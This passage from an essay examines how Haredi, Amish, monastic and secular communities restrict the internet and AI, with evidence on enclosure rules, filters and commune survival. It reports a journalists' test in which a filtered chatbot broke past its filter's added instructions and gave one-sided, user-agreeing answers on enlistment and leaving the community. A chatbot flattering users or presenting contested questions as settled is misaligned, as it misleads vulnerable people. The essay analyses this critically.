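The rabbis fear for their authority, and some say so openly. Binyamin Chuta, a Sephardic rabbi who rules on halacha (Jewish law), told Lir Spiriton of Shomrim, an Israeli investigative news site, that when people ask a chatbot about a point of law, it lists every opinion and they choose the easiest (Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*). Even a chatbot that never made a mistake, he said, would be "a rabbi that gives permission for everything". He himself would not present the opposing views and let the questioner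 choose.

This position reflects self-interest, but it also has a real argument behind it. A person who asks for a ruling is asking to be held to something, and a system that adapts to the user is bad at holding people to anything. The Amish businessman who gave up his mobile phone similarly said that people need others to help them choose well. But Chuta also wants people not to hear the other opinions at all. A sanctuary meant for moral reflection could not adopt that rule, because it would block good reasons to disagree along with convenient reasoning.

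Rabbis had the same worry about printing. The Sapir essay says that in 1529 the rabbis of Salonika forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six rabbis. Printed books did weaken the scholars who had controlled access to learning, but they also let many more people study, and the sixteenth-century chronicler David Ganz thought that the Torah would have been forgotten without printing. The essay predicts a similar outcome for AI. This is a fair warning against panic, but the comparison is limited because a rabbi can read and answer a printed book, which is the same for every reader, while a chatbot's reply exists only in one person's conversation.

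A second reason, which secular readers may find more sympathetic, is *ameilut*, or toil. Rashi, the eleventh-century commentator, taught that the essence of a life based on the Torah is to labour at studying it. A Haredi leader who spoke to Keene anonymously objected to people getting a talk for the Sabbath table from AI at the push of a button. He wants them to open the book, find a question and work out an answer: "It's not just end result. It's the process." Fader told Keene that critics of AI in universities say much the same. The same objection would apply in a sanctuary, because people who took their conclusions from a machine, however wise, would not have done the reflecting themselves.

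The rabbis at Lakewood put most weight on human relationships. One of them told Keene that people who get used to a chatbot that agrees with them will not be able to handle friction with real people, including at home. Chuta gave Spiriton the example of a man at his yeshiva who said that his wife had not spoken to him for four months, and that he had found out she was confiding in an AI. The story is second-hand and gives only the husband's side, and the silence may have had other causes. But the rabbis' worry is reasonable, since participants in *Tailored to you* felt closer to a chatbot with each session.

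Let's Talk Tech also argues that adults with ordinary internet access can use AI for particular tasks and go elsewhere for news or the weather, but a child whose phone has no internet but can reach a chatbot will take every question to it. The chatbot then becomes the child's only source of information about the outside world. If this is right, a nearly complete barrier could leave people in a closed community more exposed to a single system than no barrier would, because they would have no other outside source to contradict it.

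### A filtered computer in Bnei Brak

In the same April 2026 article, Spiriton reported a test of one of the strictest filters. In Bnei Brak, a mostly Haredi city near Tel Aviv, residents without a computer at home can use one at a small computer centre. The filter there used to allow only email and government websites. An ordinary filter can do this because it can allow or block each web address separately. A chatbot covers every subject at the same address, so a filtering company has to block it completely or try to control the conversation. The company that runs this filter said it did the latter on some AI sites by adding its own instructions to the AI.

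Shomrim typed in questions a troubled Haredi might ask. In one, a yeshiva student thought he was attracted to men and feared being sent to conversion therapy. Others were about God and serving in the army, which most Haredi men avoid and most of their rabbis oppose. The filter worked at first but failed within minutes.

The chatbot told the student that many people have similar experiences, warned him about conversion therapy, described how to contact support groups, and encouraged him to think more independently of his community. The conversation about God led to theologies that deny a supreme being exists. The chatbot told someone who felt he should enlist, although all his rabbis forbade it, that the halacha was clear and that nobody has a moral exemption when the nation is in danger. It then offered contact details for enlisting. Spiriton also prints a reply to a person whose mother said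 she would fall ill if they left the Haredi world. The chatbot said that leaving would probably hurt people, "but you also deserve to live your truth."

The test proves that this filter could fail on the subjects it was meant to block. It does not show how often the filter fails for ordinary users, who may be less persistent than journalists, whether other filters are better, or whether such replies change anyone's mind.

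It also does not show that the chatbot has a liberal agenda, as the article's title suggests. The questions about enlisting and leaving were worded in ways that favored one answer. The supposed recruit, for example, said that refusing to serve felt wrong and immoral. Chatbots often go along with the person they are talking to, so a student determined to stay in his yeshiva might have received equally warm support. A better test would ask each question many times, worded to favor each side, and compare the replies. If the chatbot mostly agrees with people, it will strengthen whatever leanings they already have, which is a different threat from pushing everyone the same way.

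The reply about the army is the most worrying of these, because the user had just said that his rabbis read the law differently and the chatbot still presented one side of the dispute as settled. A well-informed friend who supported enlistment would at least have explained why the rabbis disagreed.

### Why work defeats total bans

Many Haredi men study full time, often for years after they marry, so their wives earn much of the family's income. The Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy's *State of Haredi Society Annual Report* (2026) puts employment at 81 percent for Haredi women and 53 percent for Haredi men. Those women earn an average of 10,400 shekels a month, and the men earn 10,900. If there are equal numbers of men and women, women's share of all wages is about:

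(0.81 × 10,400) ÷ (0.81 × 10,400 + 0.53 × 10,900) ≈ 59 percent

This is rough, because the wages are from 2023 and the employment rates from 2025. But it shows how much Haredi households depend on women's jobs, and seminaries increasingly train women for work in software, data analysis and finance. These jobs are hard to do without the internet and getting harder to do without AI. If a ban forced women out of them, many men would lose the income that lets them study Torah all day, and the ban would damage the way of life the rabbis meant it to protect.

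Many Haredim in America sell goods online. Keene explains that online business suits them because men can trade anonymously and women can work from home. The Haredi leaders he spoke to accepted that AI would become an unavoidable part of online business. Frieda Vizel, who gives tours of Hasidic neighbourhoods in New York, had recently seen an AI seminar advertised in a Hasidic newspaper.

Even people who oppose AI live among people who use it. Two of Chuta's daughters, who work in graphic design and accounting, use it regularly. David, a 32-year-old from a very conservative Lithuanian community in Israel, described a meeting at which a leading rabbi said that nobody could talk about banning the internet any more, only about how much of it to allow. David told Spiriton that almost everyone he knew there consulted ChatGPT. Some of his friends had removed their stricter filters because the restrictions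 on AI made it useless for their jobs. This also removed their protection against everything else, so slightly looser filters might have kept out more.

Nobody knows how many Haredim use chatbots. A May 2026 survey reported by CTech found that 88 percent of the Israeli public used ChatGPT, but there is no comparable figure for Haredim. David's "almost everyone" refers only to people he knows.

The rule for work also has to be followed at home. *Negotiating agency* (2017), by the Israeli media scholar Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar, compares questionnaires from 82 Amish and ultra-Orthodox women. Both groups described the internet as dangerous and took pride in keeping their community's rules, though their patterns of use differed. She argues that the women are both gatekeepers and agents of change. A Haredi mother who tests software for a living fits that description well, because she may be the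 family member who knows most about AI and the one the rabbis rely on to keep it from her children.

Keene told Byron that a rabbi's strictness does not matter if nobody follows his rules. Gur now forbids its members to converse with AI even to earn a living, which tests how strict a rule can be and still be followed. If members comply for several years without losing their jobs, the economic argument against total bans will look weaker. Earlier bans on the internet suggest that exceptions for work are more likely.

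### Malki and the chatbot

Malki, who is 21, grew up in an insular Hasidic community in Israel and left it around 2025. She told Spiriton that she could not imagine having left without AI. She was already thinking about leaving, but she had learned as a child that the outside world was monstrous and had no normal people in it. She believed the same of the organisations that help people leave, and did not dare contact one until a year after she left. Until then she had only written her thoughts down for herself.

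She began to use AI when her parents were trying to marry her off quickly. She had used the internet before, but AI was different. She first asked about daily life, and her questions gradually became more personal. She asked how never touching the opposite sex affects people, and how having a large family affects someone psychologically. She also asked about work, how to tell her parents, and whether she was allowed to be angry with them. She said AI gave her "an unrestricted platform on which to think".

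A rabbi could reasonably see manipulation in this story. Malki was young, isolated and under pressure, and she was confiding in a commercial product that was always available and could not be embarrassed or hurt. She says it showed her the world as it really is, but she had little way to check. Her questions assumed that her community's customs might be harmful, and a chatbot that follows the user's lead would tend to confirm this. Her gratitude now does not rule out manipulation, because in the study of conversations with Claude, users rated the potentially harmful ones more favourably than average.

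The case for liberation is stronger, at least on her account. Her doubts came first, and she chose the questions. Nobody seems to have instructed the chatbot to draw her out of her community, and it gave her information that other people had kept from her. Her upbringing limited her thinking more than the chatbot did. It taught her to fear the people who could have described another life to her, and the right of exit means little to someone who believes there are only monsters outside. An early marriage would also have made leaving much harder.

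It was probably both in one respect, because a chatbot can give someone more options and also push her towards one of them without anyone intending it. To tell how much it pushed her, we would need to know whether it would have been just as helpful if she had wanted to stay, for instance by suggesting how to delay the marriage or find a more sympathetic rabbi. Spiriton reports no such conversation. We also have no account from anyone who took similar doubts to a chatbot and remained Haredi, and such a person would have good reason not to talk to a journalist.

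Malki might have relied less on the chatbot if she had had a person she could trust. Her community taught her to fear the organisations that help people leave, and the Rabbinical Committee blocked their phone numbers on kosher phones. A counsellor at one of these organisations could have asked what she wanted, disagreed with her, and introduced her both to people who regretted leaving and to people who were glad they had left. The community cut her off from outsiders more effectively than from the chatbot, so she took her most important questions to the chatbot.

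## Monasteries and the limits they set on the internet

Malki had to break the rules of the community she grew up in before she could think her doubts through. Monks and nuns accept their restrictions as adults, for the sake of prayer and contemplation, so a monastery is closer in purpose to a sanctuary than an Amish district or a Hasidic neighbourhood is. No one is born into a monastery, so it has to recruit every member from outside, as a new sanctuary would.

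### The Rule of Benedict

Benedictine, Cistercian and Trappist houses follow the Rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in Italy in the sixth century. Several of its provisions concern enclosure, the limits on who and what may pass between the monastery and the world. Benedict wanted the water, the mill and the garden inside the walls, so that monks would have no reason to wander. A monk needed the abbot's permission to receive a letter or a small gift, even from his parents. When he came back from a journey, he was not to tell the others what he had seen or heard. This last provision covers influence through people, which Amish and Haredi rules about devices mostly do not.

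Inside the monastery, silence and a fixed timetable protect the monks' attention. After Compline, the last prayers of the day, nobody speaks until morning. The day has set hours for prayer, work and reading, because Benedict thought idleness was the "enemy of the soul". A monk may still hear a disturbing idea, but he has little free time in which anyone could keep pressing it on him.

Monks also make a vow of stability, which means they expect to stay in one community for life. They live for decades beside people who know them well and would probably notice if their opinions began to shift.

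Benedict made it hard to join a monastery. A newcomer had to keep knocking for four or five days. During the novitiate, a trial year, someone read him the whole Rule three times so that he knew what he was promising, and he was free to leave. Benedict also let parents offer their young sons, but the Church gave this up long ago. Canon law now sets the minimum age at 17 for the novitiate and 21 for final vows. *Vultum Dei Quaerere*, a document by Pope Francis (Vatican, 2016), tells monasteries of contemplative nuns to allow nine to twelve years for the trial where possible.

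### What reaches the Carthusians of Vermont

The Carthusians, an order founded in 1084, follow their own Statutes, which are stricter than Benedict's Rule. Their only house in North America is on a mountainside near Bennington, Vermont. Mark Bauerlein found nineteen monks there when he visited for the First Things article *The Carthusians of Vermont*.

Each monk spends about nineteen hours a day alone in a cell with a walled garden. He prays at midnight, sleeps from two until half past six, and goes to bed again at a quarter past eight in the evening. His meals come through a cabinet with a door on each side, so he does not meet the person who brings them. He leaves the cell for Mass and prayers in the church, for a shared meal once a week, and for a two-hour walk on Mondays, when the monks may discuss ideas. At other times they speak only briefly, about practical matters.

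The Statutes require monks to "diligently keep themselves strangers to all worldly news". Families may visit on a few days a year, in a small building outside the walls. Catholic Culture, whose reporter the monks admitted for the 900th anniversary of their founder's death, reported two visits a year. A monk whose mother is dying may not visit or telephone her, but he may write a letter promising to pray.

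Some outside influence still reaches the monks. They choose books from a library that holds history, philosophy and literature as well as theology. One monk, Dom Johan, answers emails from strangers, and the prior sometimes travels to other houses. The monks elect the prior, who has a good deal of control over their contact with outsiders. Outside influence can therefore enter the house at only a few points, and everyone knows who is responsible for them.

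These rules limit the amount of contact much more than its content. The order forbids a monk to take a call from his dying mother, though nobody thinks the call would corrupt him, because a life of solitude with exceptions for every good reason would soon stop being solitary. A sanctuary meant only to keep out persuasive machines could allow the call, and refusing it would be cruel.

A monk may take notes on his reading, but he needs permission to keep a journal of his life in the cell. This restriction is more troubling for moral reflection, since Malki first worked on her doubts in private notes of this kind.

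### The Vatican's rules for nuns

Most contemplative nuns live less strictly than the Carthusians, but they too live in enclosure, and the Vatican has given them guidance on using the internet within it. *Vultum Dei Quaerere* says that digital culture has a "decisive influence" on how people think and that contemplative communities are not immune. It accepts digital media for training and necessary communication, but warns against using them to waste time or escape the demands of living with the other sisters.

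*Cor Orans*, the Vatican's instruction for putting this into practice (2018), asks nuns to show restraint in the content and quantity of information and in the type of communication. They may use media for information, training or work where this benefits the community. They should learn what is essential about the Church and the world and bring it to prayer, without following "a multiplicity of news". *Cor Orans* gives the reason that news and chatter can spoil the silence even when nobody is speaking.

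Each monastery's chapter, the assembly of its nuns, sets the terms for media in a written plan of community life. This form of vetting resembles an Amish council more than a rabbinical ban. The superior decides who may enter or leave the enclosure, and she needs a good reason each time, such as illness, a training course or a repair that the nuns cannot do. When outside inspectors visit, they must check that the monastery is keeping its separation from the world.

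*Cor Orans* does not mention hours, filters or kinds of device, so it has dated more slowly than a list of banned machines would have. But it also leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The Cistercian Order's *Corso online 2026* (2026) invited all the order's communities to a week of training by video in May 2026, which is plainly the sort of use the Vatican had in mind. A nun who asks a chatbot to explain a psalm could also call it training. The limit on quantity would still apply to her, but it could be enforced only if somebody knew how often she asked.

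### From the computer room to the smartphone

The best evidence on what monks do online comes from the sociologist Isabelle Jonveaux's *Facebook as a monastic place?* (2013) and her later work. She visited French and Austrian monasteries from 2009 onward, interviewed monks and nuns, and studied 50 Facebook profiles of Austrian and German monks and nuns.

Almost all the French communities kept the internet out of the cells and put computers in a shared room. A monk at Solesmes, a strict Benedictine abbey, said that a connection in the cell would be a plain contradiction. In several houses the abbot cut the connection after the last prayers of the day and restored it in the morning. The shared room was also a control, because monks could see if one of them spent hours online or looked at pages that did not suit monastic life.

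In Austria, almost all monks had the internet in their cells. Jonveaux traces the difference from France to the 1780s, when Emperor Joseph II threatened to suppress monasteries that did nothing useful for society. Austrian monks went into schools and parishes, where they still work and need the internet to do their jobs. French monasteries started again after the Revolution on a romantic idea of the Middle Ages and lived from what they produced at home. Monks with similar vows therefore ended up with very different access, largely because of their jobs, as happened among the Amish and Haredim.

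Jonveaux found no French monks on Facebook. The monks and nuns in her sample had 733 friends on average, when a typical user had about 130. She had picked people who were already on Facebook, so the average doesn't represent monks and nuns in general. But it shows that a person can live in a monastery and still have a larger audience than most people outside it.

Jonveaux's later article in Rota and Krüger's *The Dynamics of Religion, Media, and Community* (2019) adds monasteries in Africa and describes how communication became private. Until the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, the abbot or the novice master commonly read a monk's letters before passing them on. Monasteries later argued over whether to allow telephones in the cells, and then televisions. By 2019 almost every Austrian monk had a mobile phone, and most men's houses had stopped using a single shared email address, though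 many nuns still did. In October 2025, Jonveaux told more than a hundred monks and other members of religious orders in Rome that access was still shifting from shared to individual, mainly through smartphones (Benedictine Confederation's *Day of Formation at Sant'Anselmo Explores Monastic Use of the Internet* (2025)).

Many monks now try to limit their internet use. One young Cistercian allowed himself thirty minutes online a day and gave up Facebook on the days when his community ate no meat. Another monk's post announcing that he would be offline for a few days received 231 likes. Monks and nuns in both countries admitted that the internet was harder to fast from than meat. Jonveaux received emails that monks had sent at two in the morning.

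*Legitimating digital media in religious institutions*, which draws on fieldwork and 28 interviews with Benedictine monks, found that the monks justified new media in three ways: as updating a tradition, as promoting religious values, and as a matter of self-responsibility. Self-responsibility is a reasonable answer to distraction, since a monk knows when he has wasted an evening, but a weaker one to persuasion, because a responsible person can still fail to spot a false claim.

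The old practice of reading monks' letters would not be a good replacement. It stopped them from confiding in anyone outside, and a superior who reads everything can punish doubt as easily as he can catch manipulation. The shared computer room seems a better compromise. Others can see that a monk has spent every evening that week with a chatbot and ask him about it, without reading the conversation. They can't see this if he uses a smartphone in his cell.

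### Monks and AI

No monastic order appears to have published a rule on AI. The nearest thing is a February 2026 letter from Dom Matteo Ferrari, the head of the Camaldolese monks, inviting his communities to reflect on their use of social networks, smartphones and digital media generally. The Camaldolese are a branch of the Benedictines founded by a hermit, and they keep both a hermitage and an ordinary monastery at Camaldoli in Italy.

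Ferrari explained his reasons to Tridente (2026), in *Loneliness is not isolation, but a path to deeper communion*. He said he was no expert, but that people can no longer be silent and that phones have something to do with it. He called the capacity for silence "the presupposition of freedom". He also said that people learn the spiritual life from another living person, not from books or other instruments. By that standard a chatbot would be a poor spiritual director, though Tridente did not ask him about chatbots.

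St. Benedict's Abbey in Kansas has firmer rules on devices. New arrivals go through a "detox" from devices, the internet and media. Monks get a mobile phone only if their work requires one, and by custom they do not use it in the monastery's public places. The abbey's *Are We Listening to Babel or Jerusalem?* says any tool should be judged by whether it helps a monk recognise Christ's presence or obscures it. The test makes the goal clear, but a monk who enjoys discussing scripture with a chatbot could easily conclude that the chatbot passes.

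The Kansas monks also have a good way of letting outside ideas in. They eat dinner in silence while one of them reads aloud, and in 2026 they listened to Pope Leo's encyclical on AI. Everyone hears the same words at the speed of speech and can discuss them afterwards. This is almost the opposite of a chatbot, which replies at length to one person in private. The readings could include texts that the listeners don't already accept, though monasteries usually read ones they do.

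Elsewhere, individuals decide for themselves. Timothy Joyce, a Benedictine at Glastonbury Abbey near Boston, attended a talk on AI there and wrote about it in the abbey's *AI Am in Your Midst* (2026). He watches Netflix and follows his nephews and nieces on Facebook, but he refuses to have Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in his room. Facebook kept showing him invented stories in which Pope Leo had abolished Catholic beliefs. He recognised them as false because he knows the subject well, but he might have had more trouble with false stories on other subjects. He stresses that he speaks only for himself.

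Living in solitude doesn't keep AI out either. Sister Laurel (2026), a Catholic hermit who advises others on writing a Rule of Life, the document that sets out how a hermit will live, was "very impressed" by some of her conversations with ChatGPT. She found it perceptive, and talking with it took her further on some questions than she might have gone alone. This may well have been good for her thinking, but there was no community to notice that she had brought a company's product into a life arranged entirely around being alone with God.

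Seminaries, which train priests, have been quicker to write rules. St. John Vianney Theological Seminary's *Artificial Intelligence Technologies Policy* (2025) permits spelling checkers and translation tools. It also permits search engines for finding initial leads, which students must then confirm. The policy is meant to help students learn to read, write and think critically, and students and staff are supposed to help enforce it. It covers coursework but not a seminarian's private questions about his faith.

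### Recruits and gifts

A monastery can have excellent rules and still run out of monks. Catholic Herald's *Pope to nuns*, an Associated Press report from 2016, quotes a Vatican official who said that the number of contemplative nuns fell from about 55,000 in 2000 to about 43,000 in 2014. If the decline continued at that rate, the number would halve in:

14 × ln 2 ÷ ln (55,000 ÷ 43,000) ≈ 39 years

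The Amish double in a little over half that time. In Austria, the fourteen Benedictine communities had six novices between them in 2017–18.

The way recruits arrive has changed too. At Kremsmünster, an Austrian abbey with a school, 21 of the 23 monks over 65 had been pupils there, but only one of the ten youngest had. Young people now often look for a community online, and Jonveaux concludes that a monastery without a website is less likely to attract them. A monastery that left the internet completely might therefore protect its monks but have nobody to replace them.

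A monastery also has no control over its recruits' childhoods, so future members will have grown up with chatbots, and some will have confided in one for years. According to a talk for Trappists reported in SNJM's *The influence of the internet on monastic life*, young people who cannot imagine life without a smartphone must learn to live without constant use of it. Ten years of trial may be long enough for that, but nobody has yet tried it with people who have talked to AI since they were small.

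The example of the Vermont Carthusians suggests that a very strict monastery can still find recruits. They receive more than sixty serious applications a year and have room to try out one man a month. If each monk who stays lives there for 40 years, a house of nineteen monks needs only about one lasting recruit every two years, or fewer than one applicant in a hundred. But the order has only 22 houses in the world and a very large Church from which to fill them. A sanctuary without such a church would have a much smaller pool of potential recruits.

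The Vermont house also depends on outsiders for its living. Joseph Davidson, an industrial chemist, and his wife gave the monks eleven square miles of land about sixty years ago. A local firm pays to tap the maple trees, tourists pay $25 a car to drive up the monks' road to the summit, and the monks sell electricity from a small dam. This income lets them pray all day without going out to work, which neither the Amish nor most Haredi families can afford.

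St. Benedict's Monastery in Old Snowmass, Colorado, which Trappist monks from Massachusetts founded in the 1950s, closed after seventy years despite its extensive land. The Aspen Times' *Snowmass monastery listed for $150 million with Denver ranch group* reported that the property went on the market nearly a year after the monks announced the closure. The property, which covered more than 3,700 acres, sold for $120 million on 15 December 2025, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). The Wall Street Journal identified the buyer as Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, and the seller's broker said the new owner would live there (Axios, *PHOTOS*, 2025).

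Duesterberg, who had known the monastery for decades, recalls that the monks relaxed their rule of silence and became more involved with their neighbours. Comparing it with the strict house in Vermont gives only weak evidence that these changes caused the closure, because the comparison covers just two houses and the number of nuns fell even though many of them live under strict enclosure.

The Vatican seems prepared to let weak monasteries close. *Vultum Dei Quaerere* says that a monastery needs enough nuns, most of them not elderly, to govern and support itself. If it lacks them, Rome may try to revive it, attach it to another monastery or close it. The document also forbids monasteries to recruit abroad merely to survive. This is an admirable standard, because a community that will do anything to keep going may stop caring whether its members belong there. The Church can accept closures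 because it has other monasteries, which a single sanctuary would not have.

### Can a monk change his mind?

In 1751 David Hume listed silence and solitude among the "monkish virtues", which he thought served no purpose, dulled the understanding and soured the temper. Bauerlein's friends raised the question of purpose more politely when they asked him what the Vermont monks did all day.

The monks do not much mind being called useless, and they ask applicants whether they are prepared to be useless. They answer the charge about thinking by saying that other people are less free than they suppose. The Kansas abbey asks its readers what regulates their lives, and suspects that for most of them it is a phone. Bauerlein adds that immersion in media can be a kind of ignorance. Much of this is persuasive, because someone whose attention moves all day from one company's prompt to the next has little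 chance to reflect, while a monk has hours for it.

But having time to think does not guarantee that a monk can reach a different answer. The Vatican says training should lead members of religious orders to show, "in their way of thinking and acting", that they belong to Christ. The Carthusian Statutes require monks to let the cell mould them. Usually, according to Bauerlein, the first weeks are peaceful, and then prayer feels empty and God seems absent. When he mentioned how terrible the solitude must be, the prior replied that the devil is very smart. The order expects this emptiness, and the monk learns to understand it as a temptation or as a sign of how far God is above him.

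An atheist would say that a monk who doubts may have noticed something true. If the community can explain every doubt as a stage on the way to deeper faith, no doubt can count against that faith. The monks could reply that they tested their belief before they came and that nobody reopens every question each morning. That is fair, since married people and scientists also rely on commitments they do not constantly review. But it means monastic life mostly deepens a settled faith, and the monks would probably agree.

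People who might have disagreed with the order's answers have often left, and those who remain have passed a long selection for being able to live with those answers. Vermont's monks vote on each candidate several times over ten years, with white and black balls, and sometimes the prior has to tell a man to go. Others leave by choice, and the prior says that God has other plans for them, which is a kinder attitude than shunning.

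Leaving becomes harder after final vows. Under *Cor Orans*, a superior can allow a nun to live outside the monastery for up to a year, and the president of her federation of monasteries can extend this by up to two more. Any further extension or permanent departure needs Rome's consent. Under canon law, a nun who leaves cannot claim payment for her work, though the community must treat her fairly and charitably. A woman who leaves at 55 may have no savings, no recent job and few friends outside. The long trial period before final vows offers some protection, because most people who are going to change their minds can do so before they have given everything up.

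Within the faith, monks can change their minds about many things. Benedict told abbots to consult the whole community on important matters because God often shows the better course to the youngest. He also told them to listen when a visiting monk made a reasonable criticism, since God might have sent him to make it. A sanctuary could adopt both rules without sharing his theology.

Thomas Merton, whose books fill a shelf in the Vermont library, shows what this freedom can produce and where it stops. As a Trappist in Kentucky, he became a strong critic of nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, when that was unpopular among American Catholics. In 1962 the head of his order forbade him to publish any more on war, so he circulated mimeographed copies of his writing to friends. Merton believed that a monk might understand his age better by reading less front-page news. But he also read widely and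 wrote to many people outside the monastery, which the rules in Vermont would not have let him do. He had quiet in the monastery to think about the bomb, but he relied on his correspondents for much of what he needed to think about it well.

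## Why some communes last and most do not

A monastery gets its recruits, and sometimes its land, through a much larger church. People who wanted to get away from AI might have to start from nothing and without a shared religion. The closest precedents are communes, where mostly unrelated people choose to live together for an ideal and usually share some of their property, work or income. Americans have been founding communes since at least 1663, and many have broken up within a few years.

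### How a pointless rule can help

If a commune feeds its members and looks after them when they are ill, some people will join for the care and leave the work to others. The care then gets worse, and the hardest workers have the most reason to go. In *Religious extremism*, the economists Laurence Iannaccone and Eli Berman quote Charles Gide's remark that communes are "threatened as much by success as by failure", because success attracts people who lack the founders' enthusiasm.

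Communes struggle to screen out free riders because anyone can sound enthusiastic in an interview. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), Iannaccone argued that strange and apparently wasteful rules, such as those requiring odd clothes, restricted diets or limits on technology, can solve this problem even if every member is perfectly rational.

Suppose that a commune's mutual aid is worth 5 to a half-hearted joiner and 12 to a committed one. With no rules, both join. The commune then adopts a rule that costs each of them 7:

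Half-hearted: 5 − 7 = −2

Committed: 12 − 7 = 5

The half-hearted joiner stays away and the committed one still joins, but she now gets 5 instead of 12. The rule therefore helps her only if shirking by half-hearted members would have reduced the aid's value to her below 5. If it would have fallen to 4, she is slightly better off with the rule. A rule that took 6 from her benefit instead of 7 would have kept the same people out and left her with 6, so the group gains nothing by making its demands harsher than necessary.

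Strict rules also make outside pleasures harder to get, so members put more into the group. Iannaccone and Berman point out that if a church forbids dancing, films and drink, its own social evening may become the best part of a member's week. They expect strict groups to appeal most to people with poor prospects elsewhere, who have the least to give up.

This theory is hard to test on real sects because their members may follow the rules simply out of belief. In a laboratory experiment published by Oxford University Press in 2013, Iannaccone and others removed ideology. Participants divided money between a private investment and their group's common pool, and could join groups in which the private investment paid less. Free riders tended to avoid these groups, and the people who joined had more reason to contribute to the pool. So demanding a sacrifice can discourage free riding without religion,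 at least among people playing for money in a laboratory.

### Religious and secular communes

Stricter Amish churches tend to keep more of their children, as we would expect from the theory, but they are all religious. Communes allow a comparison with secular groups. In a 2000 article, the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century. Twenty years after their founding, 39 percent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 percent of the secular ones. If the risk of closing was the same every year, it was about 5 percent a year for a religious commune and 13 percent for a secular one.

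Other researchers had found similar gaps. *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites a count of 143 communes from 1776 to 1900, in which 63 percent of the religious communes lasted ten years, compared with 17 percent of the secular ones.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested whether demanding rules could explain the gap. They collected historical data on the rules that 83 nineteenth-century communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, set for their members. These covered food, clothing, possessions, sex and contact with outsiders, among other things. Religious communes had more than twice as many rules on average, and those with more rules tended to last longer. Among secular communes, the number of rules made no detectable difference to how long they lasted.

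Sosis's explanation draws on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued that treating an arbitrary rule as sacred makes it seem necessary. A member who gives up coffee to help build a fairer society may ask after a few years whether it is working, while one who gives it up for God does not expect to see results. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge similarly argued that religious communes "postpone potential failure until the next life", while secular ones promise a better life now, and members can see whether they are getting it. Religious communes may also have a leader whose authority everyone accepts when members quarrel.

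Costly rules may show no effect among secular communes because those communes had fewer rules and mostly closed quickly, which left less variation to reveal a pattern. Fifty-three groups is also a small sample, and the laboratory result suggests that costly rules can, in principle, work without religion.

The effect among religious communes may also be smaller than it looks. A commune that lasted forty years had more time to make rules than one that failed in its second year, and probably left more records for historians to count. Some of the rules may therefore have been a result of lasting rather than a cause.

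### Land, size and age

Religious communes might also have lasted longer for reasons that had little to do with religion, such as having more members. Bader and colleagues tested this on modern communes, using directories from 1995 and 2000. They traced 454 of the original 550 groups and found that 85 had closed. Over the five years, 86 percent of religious communes survived, compared with 78 percent of secular ones.

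With controls for size, age, land ownership and several other features, the difference between religious and secular communes was no longer statistically significant. Communes that owned all their land had about 2.5 times the odds of surviving that others had. The study's coefficient for population implies that each doubling raised a commune's odds by about 39 percent. Joining fees and compulsory income sharing made no clear difference, which counts slightly against Iannaccone's theory. But a fee is a weak test of the theory because someone can pay it once and forget it, whereas wearing odd clothes is a daily burden.

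Bader and colleagues conclude, more firmly than their figures justify, that religion has no simple, direct effect on a commune's survival and that almost all earlier researchers got this wrong. Before they controlled for other factors, a religious commune's odds of surviving were about 1.8 times those of a secular one. With those controls, the estimate was still about 1.5, but missing answers had reduced the sample to 233 communes, making it harder to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

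The controls may also have hidden part of religion's effect. The religious communes in the sample were about three and a half years older on average, perhaps because religion had helped them last. The directories also left out monasteries and the colonies of the Hutterites, who are Anabaptists like the Amish but hold their property in common. These are some of the strictest and most durable religious communities, and including them would probably have widened the gap.

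The five-year failure rate of 19 percent may also be too low, because the researchers left out 96 communes they could not trace. They did this to be cautious, though they think many of these communes had closed. If all of them had, the failure rate would be a third.

Religious communes clearly tend to last longer, but nobody has shown how much of the difference religion causes. Secular groups can also do some of what helped, such as owning their land. In the study's sample, 58 percent of secular communes owned their land, compared with 37 percent of religious ones.

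### The kibbutz

The most successful secular communes are the kibbutzim of Israel, though a small minority of kibbutzim are religious. Young socialist immigrants from eastern Europe set up the first, Degania, in 1910, and by 1995 there were 268, with about 120,000 members. For most of the twentieth century all of them practised equal sharing, so a manager and a dishwasher received the same. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 78*, the economist Ran Abramitzky recalls telling a man from a kibbutz that, according to economic theory, kibbutzim should not exist, because nobody would have a reason to work hard and the most talented people would leave for Tel Aviv.

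Censuses from 1961 to 1995 show kibbutz members working longer hours than other Israeli Jews. They lived, ate and worked together, so everyone knew who was shirking. A veteran of Degania described one shirker whom nobody confronted, but the atmosphere around him at dinner made him leave the next morning.

Kibbutzim found it harder to keep their talented members. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) explains the kibbutz as a form of insurance. The founders were young and did not yet know who would fall ill or who would prove able, so an equal share appealed to all of them. Once they knew, the able ones could earn more elsewhere. Common property helped to keep them because, as Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine, "you can't take your house or your share of the kibbutz swimming pool" when you leave.

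Kibbutzim also limited what members could learn. For many years they did not allow university study, and in the 1970s they still allowed only subjects the kibbutz needed, so members could study agronomy but not law. The founders were idealists and anyone was free to leave, but the kibbutzim still ended up restricting education in a way that made leaving harder.

Abramitzky used linked census records to see who left kibbutzim between 1983 and 1995. Of 1,577 working-age residents, 343 (22 percent) had left. More educated and skilled residents were more likely to leave, and this pattern was stronger than among people who moved to cities from other rural places. The few who moved into a kibbutz had previously earned about 20 percent less than people who did not. Kibbutzim tried to guard against this by screening applicants and requiring them to live there for a year or two before members voted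 on whether to admit them. A review of Abramitzky's book *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* on the Bank of Israel's website warns against generalising too freely from these twelve years, which included the worst crisis in the movement's history.

The crisis grew out of debts from the early 1980s, when inflation made borrowing cheap and many kibbutzim borrowed heavily to build houses and factories. When the government then brought inflation down, partly by raising interest rates, some kibbutzim could not repay their loans, while others suffered much less. This let Abramitzky compare communities with similar rules whose wealth had suddenly diverged.

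Richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and were more likely to keep equal sharing. Kibbutzim with a stronger socialist ideology were also more likely to keep it, but ideology explained less of the variation than wealth did and had no clear effect on how many people left. Abramitzky's evidence may understate the importance of ideology, since members' beliefs are much harder to measure than a kibbutz's wealth. Still, people seem to have stayed at least partly because of what they would lose by leaving.

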